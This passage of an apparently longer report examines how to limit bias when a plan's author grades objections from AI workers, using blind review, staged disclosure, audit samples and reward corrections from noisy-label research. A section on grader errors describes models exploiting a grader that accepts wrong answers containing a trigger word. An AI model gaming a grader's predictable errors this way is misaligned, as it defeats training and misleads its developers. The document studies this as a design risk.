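Average scores were almost the same in the two groups, so names seem to have changed which papers reviewers favoured, not how strict they were. Similarly, blind grading might stop a company's reviewers from protecting senior planners without changing the share of objections they accept.

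*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) warns that this method can find a bias that doesn't exist. Two reviewers' scores measure quality only roughly. In this experiment, the scores of two double-blind reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of 0.38. If famous authors write better papers, the quality estimate misses part of the difference, and the analysis attributes that part to fame. Under some conditions, a test designed to raise false alarms less than 5% of the time could raise them at least 50% of the time.

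*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using a single paper, written by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. A finance journal invited more than 3,300 people to review it. In the main comparison, the invitations named no author, so the names couldn't influence who agreed to take part. The manuscript then showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name.

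| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

This is strong evidence that an author's name affects reviewers' judgments, because everyone read the same text. It doesn't show which group judged best, since nobody established whether the paper deserved rejection. If a senior planner's name protects a plan as Smith's protected the paper, reviewers will reject more of the valid objections to it. The effect could be smaller for objections, because a reviewer can check a single claim about a backup more easily than judge a whole paper.

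Names also affected whether people agreed to review. Among people who replied to the invitation, 39% accepted when it named Smith and 31% when it named nobody. Reviewers who can choose which objections to grade might therefore choose by the planner's name, which is a reason to have a coordinator assign the objections.

### How often reviewers guess the author

In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017) asked reviewers at three programming conferences to name each paper's authors if they thought they knew who had written it. Between 74% and 90% of reviews contained no correct guess, though reviewers who did guess were right 72% to 85% of the time. The researchers ran the review process at these conferences and support double-blind review, but the figures are unsurprising because the conferences drew hundreds of papers and most reviewers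 wouldn't know most authors.

Planners in one company are more like the Google engineers whom Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues studied in 2019 for *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*. The team built a browser extension that hid authors' names, and 300 engineers used it for 5,217 code reviews. In ordinary reviews, which mostly take place within a team, reviewers correctly named the author 77% of the time. In reviews of coding practice, which go to a randomly chosen engineer from a large pool, the figure was less than 5%. Reviewers usually guessed from the part of the code and the kind of change, both of which they have to see to do the review.

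A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let $g$ be the share of reviewers who work out whose plan it is, and assume that they then judge as if they had seen the name. The false rejection rate is

$$R=g\,R_{\text{named}}+(1-g)\,R_{\text{hidden}}$$

Suppose outsiders reject 40% of valid objections to a senior planner's plan when they know who wrote the plan and 30% when they don't. If they guessed the planner's identity as often as reviewers guessed the author's in Google's ordinary reviews, hiding the name would lower the false rejection rate from 40% to about 38%. If they guessed it as often as in randomly assigned reviews, the rate would fall to about 30%. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that even slight doubt about the author might change a reviewer's behaviour, which would make hiding names more effective than these figures imply. They didn't test whether hiding names reduced bias.

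AI tools may make authors easier to identify. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave a language model a paper's title and abstract and the names of five researchers in the same field. It ranked the true author first 42% of the time, about twice the 20% expected by chance. Twenty human researchers scored 11%, which is worse than chance, so they are a poor benchmark. The model had no reference list or affiliations, which suggests that deleting names from a plan wouldn't always hide its author from a reviewer who asked an AI system.

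### Judging before seeing the biasing facts

Some facts can bias a grader but are also needed for a correct verdict. In the database example, the planner's reply that a second copy exists could resolve the objection. But a reviewer who reads it first may never ask whether anyone has tested the copy.

Fingerprint examiners face the same difficulty. They have to see the suspect's print eventually, but if they see it too early, they may find features in a blurred mark that aren't there. Linear sequential unmasking addresses this by having examiners analyse the mark from the crime scene and record its features before they see the suspect's print. They can revise their analysis afterwards, but the rules limit the changes, and *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that examiners should document them. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded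 version that puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory adopted a more linear approach partly because government inspectors had found circular reasoning behind its mistaken identification of a man named Mayfield.

There is better evidence that irrelevant information can distort a judgement than that withholding it until later prevents errors. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a criminal's face with three possible matches. They thought a face looked more similar if they read that the software had given it a high score, or that the person had committed similar crimes, although the experimenters had assigned both details at random. The experiment doesn't show how many errors reviewers would avoid by seeing such information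 later, but it is still a reason to hide a worker's stated confidence until the reviewer has assessed the worker's argument.

A reviewer who records an early judgement may then defend it. At ALMA, reviewers can change their rankings after reading one another's comments, but they changed only 6.5%. Most of the first rankings may have been sound, or reviewers may have been reluctant to change them. A conditional first verdict, such as "valid unless someone has tested a second copy", would give the reviewer less to defend.

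### A procedure for the database plan

A company could combine exchange, hidden names and staged disclosure as follows:

1. The planner decides whether to delay step 5 and writes a reply to the objection, attaching any evidence. Software saves the plan, the objection and the records available at that moment.
2. A coordinator removes names, job titles and any sign of the planner's decision, but leaves the technical facts alone.
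3. The coordinator chooses a planner from another department at random. To check for conflicts of interest, the coordinator asks about a list of people that includes the plan's author and several others.
4. The reviewer reads the eight steps without the objection and writes down what must be true before step 5 is safe.
5. The reviewer reads the objection and records a conditional verdict.
6. The coordinator shows the reviewer the planner's reply and evidence. The reviewer confirms or changes the verdict and gives a reason, and both versions stay on file.
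7. The final verdict becomes the worker's grade. The coordinator then reveals the names and the planner's decision.

If the planner attached a log showing that an engineer restored the records from the second copy last week, the reviewer would call the objection invalid. If the planner gave only a file name, the reviewer could ask the coordinator to have someone check the file.

The mixed list of names comes from one of the conferences that Le Goues and colleagues studied, where the chair used it to avoid revealing who the authors were. The reviewer should also be able to ask for the planner's name when necessary. Google's engineers had a button for this and used it in about 1% of reviews, sometimes because they needed to know whether the author had permission to make the change. Somebody also has to check that a planner has permission before the planner deletes customer records.

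### The costs of hiding things

*An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) reports an NIH test of whether hiding applicants' identities would narrow the gap between the scores of Black and White scientists. Staff removed identifying details from 1,200 grant applications, each of which took 2 to 8 hours to redact and another 2 to 4 hours to check. Reviewers still named the applicant or research group in 21.6% of reviews of the redacted versions. Redaction roughly halved the gap in the main comparison, but this reduction could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.17).

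An objection to an eight-step plan is much shorter than a grant application, and software could remove most of the names. Even so, if a coordinator spent 15 minutes on each objection, 100 objections would take 25 hours, in addition to the reviewers' time.

Removing too much detail can make the verdict wrong. GitLab's backups failed because the backup program was too old for the database. A coordinator who shortened a description of that program and its version to "the backup program" would have deleted the fact that made an objection valid. Lack of context was also the drawback Google's engineers mentioned most, in 48% of 233 comments. They mentioned difficulty talking to the author directly in 21%. Their measured reviewing time did not reliably differ from that of a comparison group who could see names, though 36% of the engineers thought hiding the names had slowed them down.

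Missing details can also make a plan look careless. The redacted grant applications scored slightly worse overall than the originals. Reviewers may have stopped giving well-known applicants undeserved credit, but the applications may also have read badly because applicants had written them expecting reviewers to know who they were. If the redaction did make the applications read badly, a reviewer of a redacted plan might likewise accept an invalid objection because the plan seems to have gaps.

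Anonymity can weaken accountability too. A reviewer who is never named can be careless without consequences, and a planner may take less care over an anonymous reply. Tomkins and colleagues note that the American Economic Association announced an end to double-blind review in 2011, partly because reviewers couldn't judge whether authors had conflicts of interest. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) describes a critic who calls the practice "review theater", a show of fairness that replaces harder reforms. Revealing the names after the verdict restores some accountability but lets planners return favours or retaliate.

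Hiding the fact that an AI raised an objection makes it harder for the reviewer to know which errors to look for. Suppose that AI workers often refer to database settings that don't exist, while human colleagues more often forget recent changes to the schedule. A reviewer who knows the source can check for the more likely error. The source can also help the reviewer estimate how likely an objection is to be valid. If 20% of 80 objections from AI workers are valid and 60% of 20 objections from colleagues are, a reviewer who can't see the source knows only that 28% are valid overall.

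That information is most useful when the reviewer can't check the claim. When they can, relying on the label could lead them to reject a worker's valid objection because other workers' objections were wrong. The company could instead give reviewers a list of errors common to both sources and ask them to check every objection against the full list. This would take longer, but it would keep much of the useful information without revealing the source.

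### When blinding adds something to independence

Hiding the planner's name helps most when the reviewer knows the planner by reputation but doesn't know the project, as is likely in a large company that assigns reviewers from other departments. In a team of six who discuss their plans every morning, everyone would recognise the plan, so the company would do better to find a reviewer elsewhere. Hiding names makes no difference to an outside panel that has never heard of any of the planners, though a job title could still impress the panel. For an AI reviewer, leaving out names and titles has almost no downside.

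Hiding other verdicts is useful even when the reviewer has no connection with the planner. If a second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and copies it, the company gets only one independent opinion for the price of two. The planner's own decision also needs hiding, because an outsider may assume that the planner knew best and copy it.

If the planner remains the grader, hiding other people's verdicts prevents copying and hiding the source of an objection might reduce distrust of AI, but neither makes the planner less attached to the plan.

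## Can the author keep grading if the bias is measured and corrected?

An author can probably keep grading most objections if independent reviewers regrade a random sample and the developer adjusts the workers' rewards for the errors they find. The adjustment corrects for the author's average harshness, but it doesn't show which rejections were wrong, and it works poorly when the author is harsher on some kinds of objection than on others. Changing how the author grades might reduce the bias itself, but there is less evidence for that. The statistical methods come from research on mislabelled data and biased ratings, and the findings on accountability and disclosure come mostly from laboratory experiments. None of this research involved objections to a plan.

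### Regrading a sample

An *audit sample* is a random subset of verdicts that someone else grades again. Suppose an author has accepted 300 of 1,000 objections and rejected 700. Independent reviewers regrade 70 randomly chosen rejections and find that 21 of those objections (30%) were valid. If the other rejections are similar, the author wrongly rejected about 210 objections. Another random 70 would have given a slightly different answer, so the estimate has a 95% confidence interval:

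$$700\times\left(0.30\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.30\times0.70}{70}}\right)\approx 135\text{ to }285$$

The reviewers also regrade 30 of the acceptances and find 27 valid, which implies 270 valid acceptances out of 300.

| | Author accepted | Author rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 270 | 210 | 480 |
| Invalid | 30 | 490 | 520 |

The false rejection rate is 210 out of 480, or about 44%. Allowing for chance in both samples, it probably lies between 34% and 53%. The false acceptance rate is about 6%, but it is based on only three invalid acceptances and could be between 2% and 14%.

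At half an hour each, the 100 regrades take 50 hours, while regrading everything would take 500. The precision depends mainly on how many verdicts the reviewers regrade, so an author with 10,000 verdicts would need about as many regrades. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many.

US health officials have audited rejections by an interested party in this way. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurers that provide government-funded health cover. They can refuse to approve a treatment in advance, which usually saves them money. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 large insurers made in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every case, and physicians examined the medical records in some of them. HHS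 OIG found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* gives the projected total as 1,631 of nearly 12,300 refusals that week. The audit didn't cover approvals, so the 13% is not a false rejection rate.

An audit estimates how many valid objections the author rejected, but it identifies only those in the sample. In the example, about 189 other valid objections remain rejected, and the faults they describe stay in the plan. A company could reduce the danger by regrading every rejected objection to an irreversible step, such as deleting the old tables, and sampling the rest. If 40 of the 700 rejections concerned irreversible steps, the reviewers could regrade all 40 and a random 30 of the other 660. Each of those 30 would count as 22 rejections in the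 estimate.

The reviewers' mistakes also affect the result. If they accept 90% of valid objections and 10% of invalid ones, and they judge 30% of the rejected objections to be valid, the true share is 25%. Applying the same correction to the accepted objections as well lowers the author's estimated false rejection rate from 44% to 37%.

### Adjusting the worker's reward

Once the developer knows the author's error rates, they can change the rewards to compensate. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out how to do this for a program that learns to sort items into two classes from labels that are sometimes wrong. Let $\ell(t,y)$ be the penalty for predicting $t$ when the label is $y$, which is either $+1$ or $-1$. If $\rho_{+1}$ and $\rho_{-1}$ are the chances that a label of each class has flipped to the other, they replace the penalty with

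$$\tilde{\ell}(t,y)=\frac{(1-\rho_{-y})\,\ell(t,y)-\rho_{y}\,\ell(t,-y)}{1-\rho_{+1}-\rho_{-1}}$$

On average, this equals the penalty that the correct labels would have given. The proof assumes that the two error rates are known, depend only on an item's true class, and add up to less than 1, and that labels flip independently of one another. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the need to know the rates a bottleneck in practice. An audit sample provides estimates of the rates.

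Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, apply the same idea to rewards. Let $r$ be 1 for an accepted objection and 0 for a rejected one, let $a$ be the share of valid objections the author accepts, and let $b$ be the false acceptance rate. The corrected reward is

$$\hat{r}=\frac{r-b}{a-b}$$

For the audited author, $a$ is 0.56 and $b$ is 0.06, so the reward is about 1.87 for an acceptance and −0.11 for a rejection. A valid objection then earns 1 on average and an invalid one earns 0, as with a perfect grader. If the developer wants the worker to object whenever it is more than 50% sure, they can subtract 0.5 from both rewards and give 0 for silence. The penalty for a rejection is then 0.45 times the reward for an acceptance. This is the same remedy as the smaller penalty in the earlier model of when a worker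 objects.

The corrected rewards are right on average but vary more. If the error rates were known exactly, estimating the share of valid objections with the same precision would take about 3.3 times as many corrected verdicts as error-free ones, so the author's 1,000 verdicts would be about as informative as 300 from a perfect grader. That is more than the 100 regrades alone would provide, although uncertainty about the error rates reduces the advantage.

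Some training methods also cancel the correction as a side effect, because they compare several attempts at the same task and rescale the rewards to a standard average and spread. After rescaling, 1.87 and −0.11 become the same pair of numbers as 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues avoid this by training on the corrected values without rescaling them. For a worker, the correction would survive rescaling in groups where the worker objected in some attempts and stayed silent in others, because it changes the value of objecting relative to staying silent.

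Cai and colleagues tested their method on language models solving mathematics problems, with both artificial and real grading errors, and it improved on uncorrected training. They estimated the false rejection rate during training by having a small AI model recheck a random subset of rejected answers, which amounts to an audit sample. But they assumed every acceptance was correct, which is reasonable for a strict answer-checking program and less so for a person. That assumption would have put the audited author's false rejection rate at 41%. Their checker also had no stake in the answer, and its typical mistake was to reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, such as 12/36 for 1/3.

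### Error rates that differ by objection

People who feel ownership of an idea seem to resist cuts more than additions, and this breaks the assumption that error rates depend only on whether an objection is valid. Suppose that half of the 480 valid objections call for additions and half for removals. The author's 210 wrongful rejections could then divide as follows:

| Type of valid objection | Number | Wrongly rejected | Average corrected reward |
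|---|---|---|---|
| Additions | 240 | 50 (21%) | 1.45 |
| Removals | 240 | 160 (67%) | 0.55 |

Valid removals and valid additions should both earn 1. The correction gets the overall average right, but the worker still learns that a valid removal earns less than half as much as a valid addition. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas correct only the average when error rates vary from case to case.

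Correcting each type of objection separately requires an error rate for each type. Regrading 70 rejections and 30 acceptances per type would take 100 hours for two types and 250 hours for five. Authors also differ in leniency, which varied more among the NeurIPS authors than among other graders. A correction based on a company's average planner would therefore make a fair planner's grades too generous. With five planners and two types of objection, auditing 100 verdicts for each planner and type would mean regrading all 1,000.

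Error rates can also change during training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automated graders. In one study, a grader rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. The same grader caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. An author's error rates could shift in the same way as workers improve and raise more sophisticated objections, so one audit wouldn't be enough.

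Gupta and Joshi conclude that the pattern of a grader's errors matters more than their number. Random errors mostly slow learning, but mistaken acceptances that the model can trigger at will may ruin it. In one controlled experiment, the grader accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", and the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. If an author tends to accept anything that mentions a backup, the correction makes the problem worse because it raises the reward for each acceptance from 1 to 1.87.

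### Correcting ratings without regrading them

Wang, Stelmakh and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations*, propose a method that needs no regrades. It deals with cases such as students who rate a course more kindly after getting a good grade, or authors who rate reviews more kindly after their paper is accepted. They treat each rating as

$$y_{ij}=x_i+b_{ij}+z_{ij}$$

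where $x_i$ is the quality of course $i$, $b_{ij}$ is the bias of student $j$ and $z_{ij}$ is random error. Nobody knows the size of the biases, but the university knows their likely order, because it knows who got an A and who got a C. The method looks for the qualities and biases that best fit the ratings while respecting that order:

$$\min_{x,\,b}\ \sum_{i,j}(y_{ij}-x_i-b_{ij})^2+\lambda\sum_{i,j}b_{ij}^2$$

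When $\lambda$ is very large, the estimated biases shrink to zero and the result is a plain average. The method attributes as much of the variation to bias as the order allows when $\lambda$ is zero. It uses the value of $\lambda$ that best predicts held-out ratings.

Wang and colleagues tested the correction on simulated ratings, some of them built around the real grades from ten sessions of a business statistics course. It did better than plain averages when bias was large, but could do worse when the ratings contained only random error.

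A company could treat each worker as a course and the author's grades for its objections as the ratings. The order could come from how much rework each objection would require, assuming that authors are harshest on objections that require the most. The method would then partly raise the low grades of a worker that mostly raised such objections. But if those objections are also more often invalid, the method would treat deserved low grades as bias. Wang and colleagues warn users to validate the order separately, which a company could do with an audit sample.

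The method also assumes that the biases average out to zero, so it can't detect an author who is equally harsh on everything. It estimates a worker's quality from many grades, whereas training rewards each objection separately, so it would be more useful for comparing workers than for training them.

### Changing how the author grades

Another approach is to separate the decision about the plan from the grade. If reviewers grade every objection, the company pays for all 500 hours. It is cheaper to ask the author separately whether the objection is valid and whether to change the plan. Programmers on GitHub sometimes accept an AI comment without acting on it, so the two answers can differ in practice.

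Asking two questions removes one motive for rejecting a valid objection, because the author can admit it is valid without redoing any work. Attachment to the plan could still affect the answer, since the authors Goldberg and colleagues studied seemed biased even when they had nothing at stake.

The author could also set the criteria before any objections arrive. For the database plan, one rule might be that step 5 must wait unless an engineer has restored the records from a backup in the past 30 days. This gives the author less room to choose a standard that suits the plan, although nobody can foresee every objection. A reviewer must be able to check whether the rule has been met. Even defined criteria can leave room for bias, as the NeurIPS authors' scores for coverage suggest.

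To counter a one-sided search for flaws, the company could ask the author to write the best case for an objection before rejecting it. Recchia and colleagues' tentative finding in favour of reading both sides gives this some support, though their participants didn't have to write the arguments. An author who wants to keep the plan may write a weak case. Even at five minutes each, writing cases for all 1,000 objections would take 83 hours, longer than the audit. The exercise makes more sense for objections to irreversible steps.

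### Accountability and written reasons

The effect of requiring authors to justify their verdicts in writing depends on when they learn of the requirement and who will read the reasons. The experiment in *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) supported three predictions about people who have to justify their views. People who know what their audience thinks tend to shift towards its opinion. Those who don't know its views and haven't committed themselves to a position think more flexibly and self-critically. People who have already committed to a position put most of their effort into defending it.

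A planner is already committed to a plan when the first objection arrives, so requiring written reasons may mainly produce better defences of it. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. The useful kind makes people answerable to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, without pressure to justify what they said or did before.

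A company could approximate this by telling planners about the audit before they write the plan and choosing the reviewers at random afterwards. If planners know that the reviewers like restore tests, they may accept every request for one. The company would also have to treat a change of mind as normal.

Whatever written reasons do to the author's thinking, they still give the reviewers specific claims to check.

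### Disclosing the conflict

Disclosure is a common response to conflicts of interest, and it takes almost no effort. The author could note on each verdict that they wrote the plan. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore argue in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosure can make biased advice worse.

Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. Some of the 147 student participants closely examined jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average, and advised the others on the jars' value. The others saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for accurate estimates. In one version the advisers also earned more when those estimates were accurate, but in the other two they earned more when the estimates were high.

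| Advisers' pay | Average advice | Advice compared with advisers' own estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded accuracy | $16.48 | Within $1 |
| Rewarded high estimates, undisclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 higher |
| Rewarded high estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 higher |

Cain and colleagues suggest two explanations. Advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once the other person has been warned (*moral licensing*). They may also exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect. The warning didn't fully protect the people receiving the advice, because they discounted the advice too little.

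Later experiments by other researchers found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation or face penalties. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Cain is defending his own result, but the objection applies well to planners, who usually believe their verdicts. The coin experiment is only a rough guide to how planners behave, since its advisers stood to gain money from a stranger's mistake.

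A developer who trains workers on the verdicts already knows who wrote the plan, so a note disclosing this adds no information. The note might encourage the planner to reject objections more freely, on the grounds that everyone has been warned, or to overstate how sure they are about the second copy.

### Authors who know about the audit

An audit can change the verdicts it measures. Planners who see their own error rates might improve, as clinicians at Penda Health did after similar feedback and coaching. They could also improve their figures without judging any better. If the company assesses an author only on wrongful rejections, the author can get a perfect score by accepting every objection, which in the example would mean 520 false acceptances. Auditing acceptances as well would expose this.

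An author who learns that the developer is discounting their rejections might reject more objections to offset the correction, much as the advisers exaggerated more when their conflicts were disclosed. If the author's false rejection rate rose to 60% while the developer still assumed 44%, a valid objection would earn 0.68 on average when it should earn 1. If the rate fell to 20%, a valid objection would earn 1.47 on average. A company could get a baseline by regrading some verdicts from before it announced the audit, then repeat the audit regularly.

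Authors might also keep objections out of the audit. Cain's dissertation warns that people may avoid the conditions that trigger a disclosure rule, even if this leaves them somewhat worse off. A planner could similarly persuade the worker to withdraw its objection before a verdict is recorded. To prevent this, software should log each objection when the worker raises it, and the reviewers should draw their sample from the full log, including withdrawn objections.
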